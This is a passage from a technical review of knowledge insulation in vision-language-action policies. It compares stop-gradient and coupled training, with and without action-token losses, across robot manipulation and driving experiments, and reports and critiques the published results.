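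The derivation doesn't determine what form the movement information takes in the prefix. The prefix might store facts such as "the cup is on the left, at arm's length", which the FAST positions convert into tokens over 18 layers. The expert can't attend to those positions, so it would have to convert the same facts itself. In that case, the token loss would have made the prefix better at describing the scene without putting a motor code there. Alternatively, the prefix might already hold the joint movements, and the token loss could be the same in both cases.

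The first action token is an exception because the last prefix position predicts it. That position must build a state that matches the token's output vector, and the expert can attend to the keys and values formed along the way. The code for this token is therefore the only motor code that might have to appear in the prefix.

Such a code reveals little when the commands are absolute joint positions, because the first token can already be guessed well from the robot state. Chan and Kao's experiments suggest that even when the commands are joint velocities, it usually takes two tokens to determine the direction of a reach. The backbone predicts the second token at a position that is hidden from the expert.

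### The condition for stopping the gradient

Driess and colleagues use "if and only if" to state their condition for the stop-gradient, which is that the backbone must also learn to predict actions. They are therefore claiming both that this condition is sufficient and that it is necessary.

The "only if" half means that insulation without action prediction is a mistake. Without action prediction, the actions in robot demonstrations would train only the expert, and the backbone would learn from text alone. Driess and colleagues support the claim by showing that policies with a frozen backbone performed poorly. Freezing is a harsher case, however, because an insulated backbone without FAST tokens could still learn from question answering, object locations or subtask descriptions, and some of that might help with control. Hancock and colleagues point out that the original work did not include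 tests of this combination, and in their own tests it was the weakest in most comparisons.

Hancock and colleagues list two driving policies, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that block the expert's gradient and train the backbone on question answering but not on discrete actions. The reasoning of Driess and colleagues implies that these backbones lack a training signal they need.

The "if" half is the claim that predicting tokens is enough. The mask makes this plausible for the cache in particular, because FAST positions have no other source of information about the scene. If the backbone predicts all the tokens well, the prefix must contain the scene information needed to predict them. But the expert is a much smaller network and may not be able to use all the information that the backbone can.

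The tokens also limit the precision of the backbone's training signal. FAST rounds away small details of the action chunk, while the expert is trained on the unrounded chunk. In an insulated policy, no action loss trains the backbone to represent differences that the rounding removes. The expert can recover these differences only if they are present in features the backbone learned for other reasons.

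*SHAPE* includes an experiment on whether the direct prediction has to use tokens. It replaced the FAST tokens with 64 positions that predicted the movement as continuous numbers. Like the tokens, these positions read the prefix, and the mask hid them from the expert. The new loss was scaled so that its gradient on the backbone was initially as large as that of the token loss, but from 5,000 steps onwards it was only 11 to 13% as large. Probes at layer 24 then recovered no more information than in a policy trained without FAST tokens. This suggests that a loss with an open path to the backbone also has to keep producing a large enough gradient along it.

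### Variants by training order

Policies that combine an action-token loss with a separate expert differ in when the expert joins and in what it reads.

| Policy | Training order | What the expert reads | Flow-matching gradient into the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation (π0.5 + KI) | Both losses from the start | Keys and values at each layer | Blocked |
| π0.5 | Tokens first, then both losses | Keys and values at each layer | Accounts differ |
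| MolmoAct2 | Tokens first, expert added later | Keys and values at each layer | Blocked, but the routing changes for fine-tuning |
| LabVLA | Tokens first, then both losses | Hidden states of the prefix | Blocked |
| FineART-VLA | Both losses and subtask text, starting from π0.5 | Keys and values at each layer | Blocked in the insulated runs |

Physical Intelligence calls its single-stage model "π0.5 + KI", a name that is easy to confuse with the original π0.5. In single-stage training, the expert learns to read a cache that the token loss is still changing, whereas in a policy that learns tokens first, the expert starts with a backbone that already predicts movements.

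Sources disagree about whether π0.5 is insulated. Hancock and colleagues count it among the insulated policies, but Stulp and colleagues write that the gradient runs through the whole model in its second stage, as in π0. The second account fits better with Driess and colleagues, who say that π0.5 added its expert by "joint-training", a term they also use for their own comparison model without a stop-gradient. If the second account is right, the token loss shaped the backbone throughout the first stage, before the expert's gradient could reach it.

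MolmoAct2 is an open policy from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in *MolmoAct2* that the expert reads keys and values because this worked better in their tests than reading hidden states. They also trained their own version of the FAST tokenizer on millions of trajectories from five types of robot. Hancock and colleagues say that the policy's gradient routing differs between broad training and fine-tuning for a particular robot.

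*LabVLA* first trains its backbone on FAST tokens without the expert. It then attaches the expert behind a stop-gradient and keeps the token loss active. This expert reads hidden states, whereas the expert in the key-value designs reads keys and values, on which the token loss acts directly. If the hidden states are the outputs of the last layer, as the equations in *LabVLA* suggest, no FAST position attends to them, so the token loss can change most of them only through earlier layers and shared weights.

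*FineART* starts from the released π0.5 weights and adds written subtasks to the training. In 30% of each batch, the backbone receives the overall task and learns to write the next subtask. In the other 70%, the prefix includes the correct subtask, and the policy learns to predict the movement both as FAST tokens and as a continuous chunk.

When the subtask is an input, the gradient of the FAST loss passes through the keys and values at the subtask's words. The loss can therefore train the backbone to store movement information at the positions of "pick up the plate" without changing the text. At run time, the backbone writes such a subtask and the expert attends to it. Reading the text thus reveals part of the expert's input, but not necessarily everything the backbone stores at those positions.

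## What the original knowledge insulation experiments found

Driess and colleagues tested knowledge insulation mainly on real robots. Their policies used PaliGemma as the backbone and a 300-million-parameter action expert that predicted 50 commands at a time. They measured how much of a task each robot completed, how much training the policy needed and whether the robot handled the object named in the instruction. These measurements of behaviour give only indirect evidence of how the action-token loss changed the backbone.

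### Tasks, robots and baselines

Stationary robots performed three of the tasks. In table bussing, a single arm sorted 12 objects into dish and trash containers, as instructed. In the drawer task, a single arm opened a kitchen drawer, put three objects inside and closed it, in a location that was not in the training data. In shirt folding, two arms folded a T-shirt, and the score depended on how square and smooth the result was. A two-armed mobile robot also made beds, moved dishes to a sink, put household items in drawers and collected laundry, all in unfamiliar surroundings. Each policy attempted each task ten times and earned points for partial completion.

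Specialist policies learned from data from one type of robot, while generalist policies learned from data from 12 robot configurations. The full recipe also included image captioning, question answering and object localisation.

Driess and colleagues retrained the competing policies on their own data, so that differences in demonstrations would not decide the outcome. The main policies still differ in what trains the backbone:

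| Policy | Action-token loss | Flow-matching gradient into the backbone | Vision-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | FAST | Blocked | Yes |
| Recipe without vision-language data | FAST | Blocked | No |
| Coupled variant | FAST | Passes | Yes |
| Coupled variant without vision-language data | FAST | Passes | No |
| π0-FAST | FAST | No expert | No |
| π0 | None | Passes | No |
| Frozen backbone | None | Blocked | No |

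Comparing the coupled variant with the insulated policy isolates the effect of the stop-gradient, provided both use the same data. A comparison with π0 is much harder to interpret, because the full recipe adds a token loss and vision-language data as well as blocking a gradient. Driess and colleagues ruled out one other possible explanation, the format in which the policies receive the robot's joint positions. On table bussing, their recipe worked well whether the positions were given as text or as continuous numbers, and π0 did worse with either format.

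### Task performance

The insulated policy had the highest average score on the drawer task, where the other policies often failed to open the drawer. It also came first on shirt folding. Physical Intelligence published p-values for both comparisons on its project page. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good.

| Insulated policy compared with | Drawer task | Shirt folding |
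|---|---|---|
| Coupled variant | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| π0-FAST | 0.030 | 0.782 |
| π0 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Frozen backbone | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

The insulated policy clearly outperforms π0 in both tasks. Its advantage over the coupled variant, the comparison relevant to the stop-gradient, is borderline. A single p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence with ten attempts per policy and eight comparisons. On shirt folding, the insulated policy shows no detectable difference from π0-FAST.

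The frozen backbone performed poorly on both tasks. In the design Driess and colleagues used, PaliGemma's original features were therefore not enough for the expert, and some training signal had to change them. None of the policies used a stopped gradient and vision-language training without a token loss, a combination that Hancock and colleagues later tested. The 2025 results therefore can't show how much of the improvement over a frozen backbone came from the FAST tokens and how much from training the backbone at all.

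On table bussing, the coupled specialist also performed well, but the coupled generalist completed less of the task than the insulated generalist, which did about as well as the insulated specialist. π0-FAST followed instructions well but took twice as long as the insulated policy to clear the table.

The results on DROID, with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, are less decisive. The insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of ±0.09. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference between two scores is about 0.13, which is larger than the insulated policy's lead over either of the others. The paper's main text describes the tested policy as the generalist, but its appendix describes a specialist trained only on DROID.

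On the simulated LIBERO benchmark, the recipe did best on two of the five task groups and fell well short of the best result on another. The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs a whole chunk in one pass, and MoDE is a diffusion policy.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, trained on LIBERO only | 96.6 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 84.8 | 92.7 |
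| Insulated, starting from the generalist | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | – |
| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | – |
| MoDE | – | – | – | 94.0 | 95.0 |

The recipe's weak result was on the long suite, whose ten tasks each require several steps in sequence. It scored about the same as π0 and almost nine points below OpenVLA-OFT. This simulated ranking did not hold in the table-bussing test on a real robot, where a slightly modified OpenVLA-OFT had the lowest overall performance of the policies compared. π0-FAST scored 60.2% on the long suite, about 25 points below the insulated policies, which fits the distinction between training on FAST tokens and controlling a robot with them.

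### Training speed

The insulated generalist's clearest advantage over π0 is training speed. On table bussing, it roughly matched π0's performance after 160,000 steps, while π0 needed 1.2 million, or 7.5 times as many. If the 20% of extra computation for predicting both kinds of output applies to every step, π0 still used about 6 times as much computation.

Driess and colleagues compared the policies on the mobile robot's tasks after equal numbers of training steps, and they attribute π0's weaker results to its slower learning. Longer training might therefore reduce the gap.

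π0-FAST learned as quickly as the insulated policy, and both learned faster than π0. The token loss may not account for the whole speed-up, because both faster policies train the backbone on FAST tokens and also keep flow-matching gradients out of it, while π0 does neither. The published learning curves omit the coupled variant, which has the token loss but lets those gradients through, so they don't show whether the tokens speed up learning by themselves or only when the gradients are blocked.

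### Replacing FAST with binned tokens

In one ablation, Driess and colleagues changed only the form of the action tokens in the backbone's training loss, replacing FAST with per-step binning. On table bussing, this policy did better than one trained on continuous actions alone but worse than the one trained with FAST.

The robot decoded no discrete tokens at run time, and the expert never attends to them, so the difference between FAST and binning must have reached the expert through the backbone's weights and the key-value cache they produce. This is the best evidence in the 2025 paper that the choice of token changes what the expert receives from the backbone. The comparison with continuous-only training is less controlled, because those policies differed in more than the binned tokens.

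A second version of the ablation kept only every fifth command before binning. It trained a better policy than binning every command did, even though the remaining commands describe the movement less completely. With the seven-number commands that Pertsch and colleagues list for table bussing, a 50-command chunk takes 350 binned tokens, and keeping every fifth command reduces this to 70.

That result fits Pertsch and colleagues' account of binning, since wider gaps between commands make copying the previous token less useful. But the number of tokens could matter for another reason. If every token has equal weight in the loss, 350 action tokens outweigh the text in the training mixture far more than 70 do. Driess and colleagues did not report a test that holds this balance fixed.

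Under both explanations, the better-trained backbone could hold a more accurate description of the scene or a motor code, since the expert could produce better movements from either one.

### Following instructions

Driess and colleagues separately scored whether a robot attempted the task it was told to do. This matters because a scene with several objects allows many sensible movements, and a policy can score well on some tasks from the images alone. On the drawer task, the insulated policy followed instructions better than π0 and the coupled variant, which both had trouble. The coupled variant in this comparison apparently had no vision-language data.

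Driess and colleagues report that the coupled variant also followed instructions well when the training mixture included vision-language data, citing their tests on table bussing and on unfamiliar objects. For the table-bussing generalists, removing that data harmed instruction following most in the coupled policy. The insulated policy depended less on the data, although its task completion fell slightly without it.

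In the test on unfamiliar objects, the mobile robot had to move items from a kitchen counter into an open drawer. Vision-language co-training improved generalisation to new objects more than any other choice. According to Physical Intelligence, stopping the gradient also helped significantly when the training mixture contained no web data. The two measures therefore seem to protect much the same ability, and a developer who already uses one has less to gain from the other.

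These scores show that the words of the instruction still influenced the movement, which is evidence that the backbone still uses language. If a robot picks up the spoon or the cup as instructed, the cache must contain something that distinguishes the two commands. However, good instruction following does not establish that the backbone's features are language-readable. The backbone could convert the word "spoon" into a motor code for a reach to the right, and the robot would pass the test equally well.

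### The untrained expert as the cause

Driess and colleagues attribute the harm from coupled training to the expert's random initial weights. As evidence, they cite the effect of the stop-gradient and a baseline based on Transfusion, a method that generates continuous outputs within the main network. This baseline processes actions with the backbone's own weights, so only small input and output layers start from random values. It followed instructions better than π0.

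This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the number of random weights as the cause, because a network that reuses the backbone's weights for actions also differs from π0 in other ways. The paper nevertheless says the results "strongly support" the hypothesis, while the project page calls it only "one hypothesis".

A more direct test is to train the expert before connecting it to a trainable backbone. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first taught an expert to predict movements from images alone, with the backbone frozen and the instruction hidden from the expert, then added the instruction and trained further. In a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, the coupled policy succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 84% of attempts when the expert was prepared this way and 56% when it started from random weights. The insulated policy with a prepared expert reached 74%, so the stop-gradient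 was no longer an advantage on this test.

Stopping the gradient without preparing the expert gave no clear benefit. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 56% to 58%, and success with unfamiliar containers fell from 66% to 40%. These insulated policies had no action-token loss, so they did not test the full recipe, and their backbones were apparently frozen in practice. The insulated policy with an unprepared expert succeeded with familiar objects in 90% of attempts, which shows that a frozen backbone can support a working policy in another design. The frozen backbone's poor results in the 2025 experiments may therefore depend on the expert and the tasks.

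Xu and colleagues also propose a reason an untrained expert would produce harmful gradients. A demonstration contains many images but usually only one instruction, and the images often make that instruction easy to guess. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. If the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, given the image, is at most ε, then the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy that uses it. An untrained expert can therefore get most of the available improvement from vision alone, and its gradients then train the backbone to support that shortcut.

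The bound also applies to FAST tokens, because they come from the same demonstrations. A token loss therefore doesn't remove the incentive to ignore language. The starting point is different, though, because the pretrained backbone already relates words to images when it begins to predict tokens. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policies still sometimes ignore instructions, and they suspect that correlations in the training data are the cause.

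Some developers have not accepted the case for a stop-gradient. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy whose backbone is trained on discrete action tokens and also receives the gradient from the action expert.

Driess and colleagues inferred both the damage to pretrained features and the acquisition of motor representations from scores on robot tasks. They did not test these claims about the backbone's internals by fitting linear probes to its hidden states, projecting those states onto the vocabulary or comparing them with PaliGemma's original states. The later *SHAPE* experiments did probe backbone features with and without FAST tokens, but in policies where gradients from the action expert also trained the backbone.

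## Separating the token loss from the stopped gradient

Knowledge insulation changes the backbone's training by blocking the action expert's gradient and adding an action-token loss. Separating the two effects requires comparing insulated and coupled policies, each with and without the token loss. Driess and colleagues did not train an insulated policy without the token loss, except with the backbone frozen. In November 2026, Hancock and colleagues compared all four combinations, first in driving and then in simulated robot manipulation.

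### How the driving experiment isolates the token loss

The driving policy joins a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone to an action expert that reads the backbone's keys and values at every layer. The expert predicts the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of acceleration and path curvature, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns these into positions. Before each prediction, the backbone writes a short rationale that names the relevant road users and the intended response. With the token loss on, the backbone also learns to predict the same 64 pairs as 128 discrete tokens. With one token per number, the tokens appear closer to per-step binning than to FAST.

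To turn the loss off, Hancock and colleagues leave the correct action tokens in the input sequence but stop counting them as training targets. The token loss for one example is

L = (Σ_O ℓ_i + p Σ_F ℓ_i) / (|O| + |F|)

where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy at position i, F is the set of 128 action positions and O is the set of all other target positions, such as the words of the rationale. The switch p is 1 with the action-token loss on and 0 with it off.

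The denominator is the same whether or not the action tokens count towards the loss, so each token in a 40-token rationale has a weight of 1/168. Dividing by the active targets alone would raise that weight to 1/40 when the action tokens are excluded. The experiment would then also be testing the effect of making language training more than four times as strong.

The expert's cache ends at the marker before the first action token, so the expert can't read the correct tokens in any condition. The insulated and coupled versions start from the same weights, train on the same batches, and differ only in the backward pass. All four policies also train on vision-language data, which makes up just over half the batches once both parts are training.

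Hancock and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training orders, each 300,000 steps long:

| Training order | First 100,000 steps | Last 200,000 steps | Backbone updates | Expert updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | Both parts | Both parts | 300,000 | about 145,500 |
| Backbone first | Backbone only | Both parts | 300,000 | about 97,000 |
| Expert first | Expert only, backbone frozen | Both parts | 200,000 | about 197,000 |

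The rows differ in update counts, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Within the backbone-first row, removing the token loss also changes the data, because the backbone is then not trained on driving trajectories in its first 100,000 steps. The concurrent order avoids both problems and gives the cleanest comparison.

### Driving results

Open-loop error is the average distance between positions on the predicted and recorded trajectories. In concurrent training without the token loss, coupling reduced this error by 26% on 1,434 ordinary scenes and by 24% on 273 unusual ones. With the token loss, the insulated policy was slightly more accurate than the coupled one on the ordinary scenes and about as accurate on the unusual ones. In the other two training orders, insulation also clearly increased the error only when the token loss was off.

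In closed-loop tests, the policy's own commands move a simulated car and so determine what its cameras see next. Each policy drove through 827 scenes five times. The table gives the average route progress.

| Training order | Tokens on, insulated | Tokens on, coupled | Tokens off, insulated | Tokens off, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
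| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

In concurrent training, adding only the token loss raised progress from 0.425 to 0.600, and adding only the expert's gradient raised it to 0.601. If these gains were independent, using both signals would raise progress to 0.776. It rose to 0.703, so the gains overlap by about a fifth of their sum. Most of the two signals' benefits therefore add up in closed-loop driving, although the signals are nearly interchangeable for open-loop accuracy.

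Hancock and colleagues do not establish why the two tests differ. One possible reason is that small errors in closed-loop driving take the car to positions that the training data rarely cover. The simulator also ends a run after a safety event and stops counting once the car is four metres from the recorded path, so occasional large errors affect the result more than they would affect an average distance.

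Coupling no longer helps in the backbone-first order with the token loss on, where the two policies scored 0.648 and 0.646. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 use this order. A developer who first trains the backbone on action tokens may therefore lose no route progress by insulating it afterwards, although the concurrent coupled policy still went further than either backbone-first policy.

Collision rates favour insulation more than route progress does. With the token loss on, the insulated policy had an at-fault collision rate of 0.076 and the coupled policy 0.117 in the backbone-first order, compared with 0.061 and 0.097 in the expert-first order. Both backbone-first policies drove about 129 metres on average, so distance does not explain the coupled policy's higher rate. In concurrent training the rates were almost equal, at 0.087 and 0.090.

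The policy with the most route progress left the road or caused a collision at a rate of 0.226. The insulated backbone-first policy with the token loss had the lowest such rate of all twelve policies, 0.203. The best routing therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about progress or about avoiding accidents. The token loss reduced at-fault collisions in five of the six comparisons, including two of the three with coupled policies.

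### Driving rationales

If the expert's gradient damaged the backbone's use of language, the coupled policies should write worse rationales. Hancock and colleagues scored the rationales with Lingo-Judge, a classifier that compares each one with a reference text. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that passed.

| Training order | Scenes | Insulated, tokens on | Insulated, tokens off | Coupled, tokens on | Coupled, tokens off |
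|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | Ordinary | 64.7 | 56.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Concurrent | Unusual | 41.4 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Backbone first | Ordinary | 63.9 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| Backbone first | Unusual | 39.2 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 39.6 |
| Expert first | Ordinary | 64.4 | 62.0 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Expert first | Unusual | 45.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 39.2 |

Insulation did better in seven of the 12 comparisons and coupling in five. Most of the differences were small relative to the 95% confidence intervals, which were about ±2.6 points on ordinary scenes and about ±6 on unusual ones. Insulation gave no consistent benefit under this training mixture.

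The outlier is the concurrent insulated policy without the token loss, which passed only 56.6% of the time on ordinary scenes, although its backbone learned from text alone. Learning to act might improve the rationales, since each one includes the intended driving response.

The expert-first result makes that explanation less certain. In an insulated policy without the token loss, the expert's training can't affect the backbone. The concurrent and expert-first backbones therefore trained on the same kinds of data with the same losses, but the concurrent one scored 56.6% after 300,000 steps and the expert-first one scored 62.0% after 200,000. Training length, the learning-rate schedule or chance could account for most of the low score. Each condition had only one training run, which isn't enough to separate these causes.

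### Manipulation results

For manipulation, Hancock and colleagues used concurrent training and FAST tokens in two policy families. One was their re-implementation of π0.5, trained for 400,000 steps on equal parts of robot and vision-language data. The other was MolmoAct2, trained for 300,000 steps on 90% robot data and then for another 1,000 to adapt it to the test robot. Each policy made 50 attempts at each of three simulated tasks: stacking blocks on a tray, putting food in a bowl and placing a sponge on a frying pan. The table gives average task progress.

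| Policy family | Insulated, FAST on | Insulated, FAST off | Coupled, FAST on | Coupled, FAST off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 re-implementation | 19.5% | 10.3% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 14.5% | 24.3% | 36.5% |

Insulation without FAST was again the weakest condition. It also removes more of the backbone's training signal here than in the driving experiment. With FAST off, the sequence has no action tokens and robot examples contribute no token loss, so an insulated backbone learns nothing from the robot data. In the driving experiment, the insulated backbone still learned to write rationales about road scenes.

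Unlike in driving, the token loss did not help the coupled policies. In MolmoAct2, adding it reduced progress from 36.5% to 24.3%. If the token loss had merely duplicated the expert's gradient, progress should have stayed about the same. The drop suggests that the two losses pulled the shared weights towards different features, though with only one run per condition, it could also be due to chance.

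All these scores are low, and they include credit for bringing the gripper within 20 centimetres of an object, which the robot keeps whatever happens next. A policy that approached every relevant object and lifted none of them would average 31.7% across the three tasks. Much of the difference between conditions could therefore come from whether the arm goes to the right place, and little from how well the robot handles objects.

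The released MolmoAct2 model reached 32.9% after the same 1,000 steps of adaptation, compared with 22.0% for the concurrent insulated version. The released model's backbone had learned FAST tokens before the expert was added, which again suggests that training order matters for insulated policies. But the two models' data mixtures also differed, and Hancock and colleagues adapted the released model with coupled training.

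### Wall-OSS-0.5 on real robots

X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* had already compared insulated and coupled training on real robots, testing four training strategies on five tasks. The policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, joins the Qwen2.5-VL-3B backbone to an action expert and replaces FAST with a learned tokenizer, which did better than FAST in the developer's own test. Every training run started from the pretrained backbone, lasted 70,000 steps and included vision-language data.

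| Strategy | Action-token loss | Flow-matching gradient into the backbone | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Yes | Passes | 57.0% |
| Insulated, then coupled | Yes | Blocked at first, then passes | 49.6% |
| Flow only | No | Passes | 36.6% |
| Insulated | Yes | Blocked | 31.9% |

The insulated policy had the lowest score on every task, although it was marginally ahead on question answering. Its flow-matching loss fell more slowly than the coupled policy's and ended higher. X Square Robot concludes that the expert underfit, meaning it did not learn even the training movements well. The expert gets scene information only from the backbone, so one explanation is that the features trained on tokens lacked something the expert needed. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, because this one lasted only 70,000 steps, while Hancock and colleagues trained for 300,000 or more.

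When training was coupled, adding the token loss also made the expert's flow-matching loss fall faster than in the flow-only policy, and it reached a similar final value. The attention mask hides the action tokens from the expert, so this speedup must have come through the backbone.

### A small gradient with a large effect

X Square Robot also reports that, after the early stage of training, the flow-matching loss supplies only about 5% of the backbone update, and the action-token and vision-language losses supply the rest. The flow-matching and action-token gradients are positively correlated, so the two losses tend to change the backbone's weights in similar directions. The vision-language gradient is largely orthogonal to both. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* describes these results in words and gives no value for the correlation.

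The positive correlation helps explain how a token loss can substitute for the expert's gradient. It is harder to explain why blocking 5% of the update would lower task progress by 25 points.

A two-weight example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the token gradient is (10, 0) and the flow-matching gradient is (0.3, 0.4). The flow-matching gradient has length 0.5, about 5% of the combined length, and the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.6. Both push the first weight in the same direction, but the token gradient is much larger there. Only the flow-matching gradient changes the second weight, so blocking it leaves that weight unchanged throughout training. If the expert needs a feature that depends on the second weight, the token loss cannot supply it, however large its gradient.

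The optimizer may strengthen this effect. X Square Robot trains most of the network with Muon, which rescales each weight matrix's update so that its strong and weak directions are similar in size. A weak component of the gradient can therefore change the weights more than its share of the gradient suggests. It is unclear whether the 5% refers to the update before or after this rescaling.

The share also depends on the loss weights. X Square Robot multiplies both token losses by 0.01 because its flow-matching loss is about a hundred times smaller. The share also excludes early training, when the flow-matching loss may have contributed more.

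### Is the untrained expert the problem?

Driess and colleagues attribute the harm from coupling to the expert's random initial weights. If that were the main cause, a policy should do best when the gradient stays blocked until the expert has learned something. In the Wall-OSS-0.5 comparison, this strategy scored 7.4 points lower than coupling from the start. In the driving experiment, the coupled policy with the token loss made less progress when the expert trained first (0.625) than in concurrent training (0.703), but training the expert first also gave the backbone a third fewer updates.

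Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that preparing the expert greatly helped a coupled policy. Their preparation hides the instruction from the expert, whereas Hancock and colleagues describe no such restriction. The two groups also measured different things, and an untrained expert might harm the backbone's response to unfamiliar instructions without reducing progress on a familiar route.

Once the expert is prepared, the results of Xu and colleagues mostly favour coupling. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that swaps the positions of objects or changes which object the instruction names, the average success rate was 19% with the backbone frozen and 27% with coupled training. In a separate pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the insulated policy did slightly better, with 62% against 58% for the coupled policy. None of these policies had a token loss, so the results add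 evidence only to the tokens-off half of the comparison and don't show how insulation performs with tokens.

The same benchmark shows a limit of the full recipe. Xu and colleagues found that π0 failed every LIBERO-PRO test, while π0.5, which they class as insulated, succeeded in up to 38% of attempts when objects changed places. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. The two models also differ in their training data, so insulation may not explain the improvement over π0.

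### What the token loss adds to the backbone

Without the expert's gradient, the token loss raised progress in every closed-loop comparison, across all three driving orders and both manipulation families. When the expert's gradient also reached the backbone, the effect of the token loss ranged from a gain of 20.4 points in Wall-OSS-0.5 to a drop of 12.2 points in MolmoAct2. Differences between tokenizers may explain some of this range, but no experiment varied both the tokenizer and the gradient routing.

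The results from the insulated policies show that the token loss adds action information to the backbone. In the concurrent driving runs, the two insulated policies had the same architecture, data mixture and starting point, and differed only in whether the future-action tokens counted as targets. The expert can't attend to those tokens, and its gradient can't reach the backbone, so the gain from 0.425 to 0.600 must have come through features that the token loss changed. The 2025 tests of binned tokens implied the same effect, but this comparison also keeps the weight of the language training fixed.

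The information could reach the expert through the wording of the rationale, which the expert also reads. Better rationales might lead to better driving, and in concurrent training the token loss improved both. In the backbone-first order, however, the token loss raised the insulated policy's route progress from 0.555 to 0.648, while the rationale pass rate barely changed on ordinary scenes (63.0% to 63.9%) and fell on unusual ones (44.7% to 39.2%). At least some of the useful information was therefore probably in features that the rationale score does not reflect.

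As with the 2025 results, these features could be something other than motor codes. For example, a backbone that represents the distance to the next car more precisely would also help the expert brake at the right moment, even if the rationale mentions only "the car ahead".

Partial substitution also does not show that the two signals teach the same features. They could reduce the same errors in different ways, and the drop in MolmoAct2 suggests that they sometimes conflict. The expert's gradient can also put movement information into the backbone. The coupled driving policy without the token loss matched the insulated policy with it, although its backbone had never learned to predict an action token. Dropping the token loss would therefore not be enough to keep movement information out of the backbone if the policy then relied on coupled training.

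### Insulation as a default

Driess and colleagues set a condition for stopping the gradient, which is that the backbone must also learn to predict actions. The driving and manipulation results support half of this condition. Insulation worked poorly without action prediction, but adding action prediction made insulation a sensible choice for open-loop accuracy and not for route progress in concurrent training or for manipulation. Hancock and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the routing together with the token loss and the training order, rather than insulate by default.

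The 2025 experiments seemed to favour insulation even with the token loss present, but several differences stand between them and the later work:

- **Robot data.** The π0.5 re-implementation learned mainly from DROID, which contains about 350 hours of demonstrations. The published π0.5 model used more than 10,000 hours.
- **Tokens.** The 2025 policies used FAST, the driving policies appear to use one token per number, and Wall-OSS-0.5 uses learned tokens. The manipulation policies also used FAST and still did better with coupling, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation.
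- **Training order.** The main 2025 recipe trained both parts together. The advantage of coupling in the 2026 driving tests was largest in that same order, so training order makes the disagreement harder to explain.
- **Test environment.** Hancock and colleagues ran all their closed-loop tests in simulation, and their open-loop driving tests used recorded scenes. Wall-OSS-0.5 favoured coupling on real robots, however.
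- **Statistical strength.** Hancock and colleagues trained one policy per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The 2025 comparison of insulated and coupled policies rested on few attempts and gave only borderline differences.

The largest difference may be in what the tests measured. In 2025, insulation most clearly improved instruction following when the training mixture contained no vision-language data. The 2026 policies all trained on vision-language data, and each manipulation task used one fixed instruction, so these experiments could hardly have detected the damage that insulation is meant to prevent. The newer evidence tends to favor coupling for task progress in policies that already train on vision-language data, but it does not overturn the 2025 finding on instruction following.

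Many developers still insulate the backbone. Kadam and Parsa present knowledge insulation as a refinement that applies across several families of robot policy. *DM0* (2026), which describes a policy for robots and other physical systems, stops the expert's gradient on robot data to avoid eroding the backbone's semantic knowledge, and adds discrete action tokens for the same reason as the original recipe. *LabVLA* reports directly, though briefly, that coupled training made the prefix features less reliable for the expert.

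The largest example is Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a policy with about 5 billion parameters that keeps both the stop-gradient and the FAST loss. It folded T-shirts on a robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, and it matched expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. Insulation is clearly compatible with strong performance at this scale, but only a matched comparison could show whether a coupled version would do better.

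A developer can also protect the backbone's features by limiting what the expert reads. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy whose expert reads the part of the cache that holds the scene and the written reasoning, but not the positions added later for robot state and action queries. The expert's gradient still trains the backbone, whereas a stop-gradient would block that gradient without limiting what the expert reads.

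## Whether the trained backbone can still answer in language

Developers insulate a backbone mainly to preserve its ability to use language, which task progress measures only indirectly. Researchers can test that ability more directly by asking the trained model questions about images, checking whether the robot acts on the object a word names, or rewording a familiar instruction. These tests measure the ability through behaviour, without examining the network's internals.

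A correct answer about an image shows that the network contains the information and can express it in words, but not that the action expert uses the same feature to move the arm. A wrong answer may mean that the network no longer represents the fact, that it represents the fact without linking it to the right word, or that it no longer tends to answer questions. Grounding tests, in which the robot has to go to a named object, probe the features that steer the arm more directly, but a robot can also fail them because it moves clumsily. Tests that reword the instruction give the weakest evidence, because a policy that ignores the instruction passes them whenever the image alone makes the task clear.

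### Policies trained on action tokens alone

OpenVLA has no action expert, so only the loss on binned action tokens trained its backbone on robot data. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built on.

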